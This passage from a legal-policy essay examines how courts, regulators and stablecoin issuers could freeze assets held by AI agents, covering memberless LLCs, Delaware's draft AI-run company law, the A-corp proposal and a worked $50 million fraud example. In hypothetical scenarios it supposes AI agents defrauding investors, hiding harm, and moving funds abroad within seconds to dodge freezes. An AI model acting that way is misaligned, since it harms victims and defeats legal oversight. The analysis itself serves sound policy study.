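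A legally doubtful freeze could still last a long time. Banks and issuers would probably obey at once. The AI system could not sue, and its operator might prefer to stay hidden. The most likely challengers would be outsiders who could no longer use something because of the freeze, like the Tornado Cash users, whose case took more than two years.

### Injunctions without a defendant

English courts can freeze the assets of persons unknown, but the claimant has to describe the defendants as people or companies. A claimant who suspects that an AI system holds stolen tokens can sue "the persons who operate or control" the wallet. The judge doesn't need to know at the first hearing whether those people exist. They probably do in most cases today, since somebody set up the agent and put money in its wallet.

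A freezing injunction protects a future judgment. If it later turned out that no person or company was behind the AI system, the injunction would lose its purpose, because a court can't give judgment against something that can't be sued.

The claimant would do better to sue whoever holds the assets. An exchange is a legal person, and a judge can order it to freeze particular tokens while the claimant tries to prove ownership, as the Abu Dhabi court did after the Binance theft. If the exchange then names the customer who opened the account, the claimant may have an ordinary defendant.

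Threats of contempt work only on the humans and companies involved. Software can't be imprisoned, and fining it would matter only if the court could collect the money. A judge can imprison an operator for refusing to give up a key, or fine a developer who ignores an order to shut the system down. These threats fail if the person has lost control of the key or the system, because courts don't generally punish people for failing to do the impossible.

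### Accounts that regulators can reach

Banks and exchanges are supposed to check who their customers are, so an account that an AI system uses should be in the name of a human or company. The account holder is an obvious target for regulators, and could be a relief defendant even without having taken part in the fraud. It should not matter that software made every trade, though the SEC does not seem to have tried this approach in a case involving an AI agent.

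The regulator still has to show that someone broke the law. The Heinz case began with unknown traders, but everyone assumed they were human. A judge might grant the first 14-day freeze on the same assumption, but the regulator would then need evidence about who set up the agent and what they told it to do.

Regulators can do little where there is no account. In *Decentralized Autonomous Organizations and the Anti-Money Laundering Challenge*, Uri Volovelsky and Sivan Shlomo Agon make this point about organisations run by token holders' votes, which had over $30 billion in assets by their count. They argue that anti-money-laundering rules assume there are identifiable firms that can check customers and report them. An AI system that holds its own key has no such firm between it and the blockchain.

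### Issuers and the missing account holder

An issuer can freeze an AI system's stablecoins as easily as anyone else's. An order under the GENIUS Act will not have to name an owner, but officials will still need a legal basis for it.

The greater risk is that an issuer freezes the wrong wallet. An AI agent depends on its operator to notice the freeze and object, whereas a human holder can call a lawyer. If an agent pays suppliers for a hundred small businesses from one wallet, a mistaken freeze could hold up all the businesses' orders before anyone found the cause.

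### A company left under software control

An AI system can't own property, but a company can, and Bayern thinks existing law lets software run a company that has no humans in it. His argument concerns limited liability companies (LLCs), an American type of company whose owners, called members, can write most of its rules.

In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) describes a founder who sets up an LLC and adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to follow the decisions of software. The founder then gives up membership. If the company survives without members, the software can in effect sign contracts and own property through it. Bayern argues that this needs to work in only one state, since other states generally accept the law of the place where a company was formed.

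Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, objects to the last step. In Bayern's summary, Scherer thinks courts would not let an LLC continue after its only member had left, even if the statute's words allowed it, because that would defeat the statute's purpose. State laws may also dissolve a company that has had no members for a set time, such as 90 or 180 days. Bayern replies that courts rarely overturn a company structure that follows the statute, and that businesses could get much the same result while keeping formal members.

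Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, worries that Bayern is right. LoPucki argues that algorithms could use such companies to operate beyond regulators' effective reach, and wrote that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting Bayern's premises.

A court could freeze the assets of a company controlled by software more easily than those of software alone. The order could name the company, and the company's bank would obey it even if no people remained in the company to read the papers. Bayern accepts that such a company would remain subject to outside regulation, and that a state could sue to dissolve it. If the software could not hire a lawyer, the company could lose by default.

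LoPucki's concern is stronger if the company keeps its own crypto keys. A judge could then issue a judgment against the company but would have no director to threaten with prison. No court appears to have decided whether a company with no members can remain under software control.

### Delaware's draft law

Delaware is considering whether to allow AI-run companies that would still have a human or corporate owner. The state's Secretary of State announced the plan in July with the founder of Norm Ai, which is working with the state on it. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) wrote that several states' laws do not clearly prevent an AI agent from running a company alone.

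Under the draft, each company would have one owner, either a human or a Delaware entity, and an AI agent would manage the business. The company could sue and be sued, and it would need a registered agent with a staffed office in Delaware to accept court papers. A company with no owner would dissolve, so Bayern's ownerless company could not exist in this form.

Several of the draft's rules would help someone trying to freeze the money:

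- The owner must swear that it can shut the AI agent down.
- The company must keep a minimum amount in cash or short-term securities, which would normally be at a bank or broker.
- The official in charge could end a test and dissolve the company immediately, on "reasonable grounds" to believe that the owner was breaking the law or about to.
- Delaware's Court of Chancery could appoint a receiver to wind up the company.

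But the official's power does not itself freeze anything, and the draft doesn't specify who must hold the keys to the company's crypto. A receiver who could not get the keys would have authority over the tokens but could not move them. A claimant could not usually turn to the owner's assets instead, because the owner would generally not be liable for the company's debts as long as the company had enough capital, with exceptions for fraud and wilful lawbreaking.

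James Comer, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan on 26 October, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Quinn reports that nobody had introduced the bill by 19 November.

### Proposals for legal duties and rights

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) want the law to act on AI systems directly. In *How to Count AIs*, they argue that punishing humans will not be enough once agents work for long periods with little supervision. An agent that can advance its goals by causing harm may do so without telling anyone. The three scholars want courts to be able to confiscate such an agent's funds, so that competent agents have a reason to avoid the harm.

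To freeze an AI system's assets, a court has to know which system was responsible, which is difficult because AI systems can copy themselves, merge and disappear. One proposal is an "A-corp", a corporation that AI systems run but identifiable humans own. It would hold property and could be sued in its own name. A transfer of its assets would have legal effect only if it carried the A-corp's digital certificate.

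An A-corp would give a judge a name, a human owner and a set of assets to freeze. The threat of a freeze might also be effective against the AI system itself, because it would need money and computing power to pursue its goals. But even if a court refused to recognise a transfer, a key holder could still send the tokens on a blockchain unless someone had built the certificate into the wallet.

Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that the law should impose duties on AI agents, even if the agents have no rights, and that developers should build agents that refuse to break important laws. An agent built this way would presumably not move its bitcoin once it learned of a freezing order. That would work in a case where every existing tool fails, but the agents that courts most need to stop may not have been built this way.

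Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre oppose both AI personhood and companies run only by machines, which they think would gradually take power away from humans. In *The Rights Monster* (2026), they recommend that a human control every AI system, that developers register AI systems, and that courts be able to read how a system reached its decisions.

The A-corp's supporters and opponents both want the law to link AI systems to identifiable humans. Such a link would help with most freezes and doesn't require AI personhood. Personhood would let plaintiffs sue the AI system itself, but it would not give the court the system's private key.

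### Freezing $50 million

Suppose an AI system has defrauded American investors and controls $50 million. A Delaware company's bank account holds $20 million, a private wallet holds $20 million in stablecoins, and a second holds $10 million in bitcoin. Investigators have traced the investors' money to all three but do not know who set up the system or whether a human still directs it.

| Asset | Order | Evidence | Likely delay | Amount frozen |
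|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million at the bank | Restraining order without notice, for up to 14 days | Probable cause, and a risk that notice would jeopardise the money | One or two days | $20 million (100%) |
| $20 million in stablecoins | Police request to the issuer, followed by a court order | No fixed standard for the request, then probable cause | Under an hour if the issuer acts on the request, or days if it waits for the court | About $14.4 million (72%) |
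| $10 million in bitcoin | Restraining order without notice | Probable cause, and the same risk | One or two days for the order, which has no effect without the key | $0 (0%) |

The stablecoin figure is based on the share that Tether stopped on the first night of the Binance theft. If the issuer stops the same share, the authorities freeze $34.4 million, or 69% of the total. If the issuer instead acts before any tokens move, they freeze $40 million, or 80%. If it waits for a court order and the wallet is empty by then, they freeze only the $20 million at the bank, or 40%.

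Investigators might not be able to freeze even the bank balance in time. Software that monitors its own accounts could react to the first freeze within seconds, so investigators would want to contact the bank and the issuer at the same time. If they ask the issuer first, the system might send the bank money abroad before a judge rules on the application to freeze it.

If OFAC already had a file on a foreign operator, it could designate that person and block the first two assets on the day of publication. A designation would be hard to justify if there were no known operator and no sign of a foreign interest.

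Before the restraining order on the bank account ran out, prosecutors would have to get an extension or file a forfeiture complaint. By then the bank's records may have identified the person who opened the account. Prosecutors have an ordinary fraud case if that person designed the fraud, but they may have no crime to prove if the person gave the system a lawful task and knew nothing of the fraud. The investors could still sue the company, which is a legal person, to get their money back.

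The bitcoin would stay at its address until the system spent it. Investigators could watch the address and ask an exchange to freeze any of the coins that reached the exchange. They could also look for the computer that stores the key, and if they found it in time, they could move the $10 million to a government wallet.
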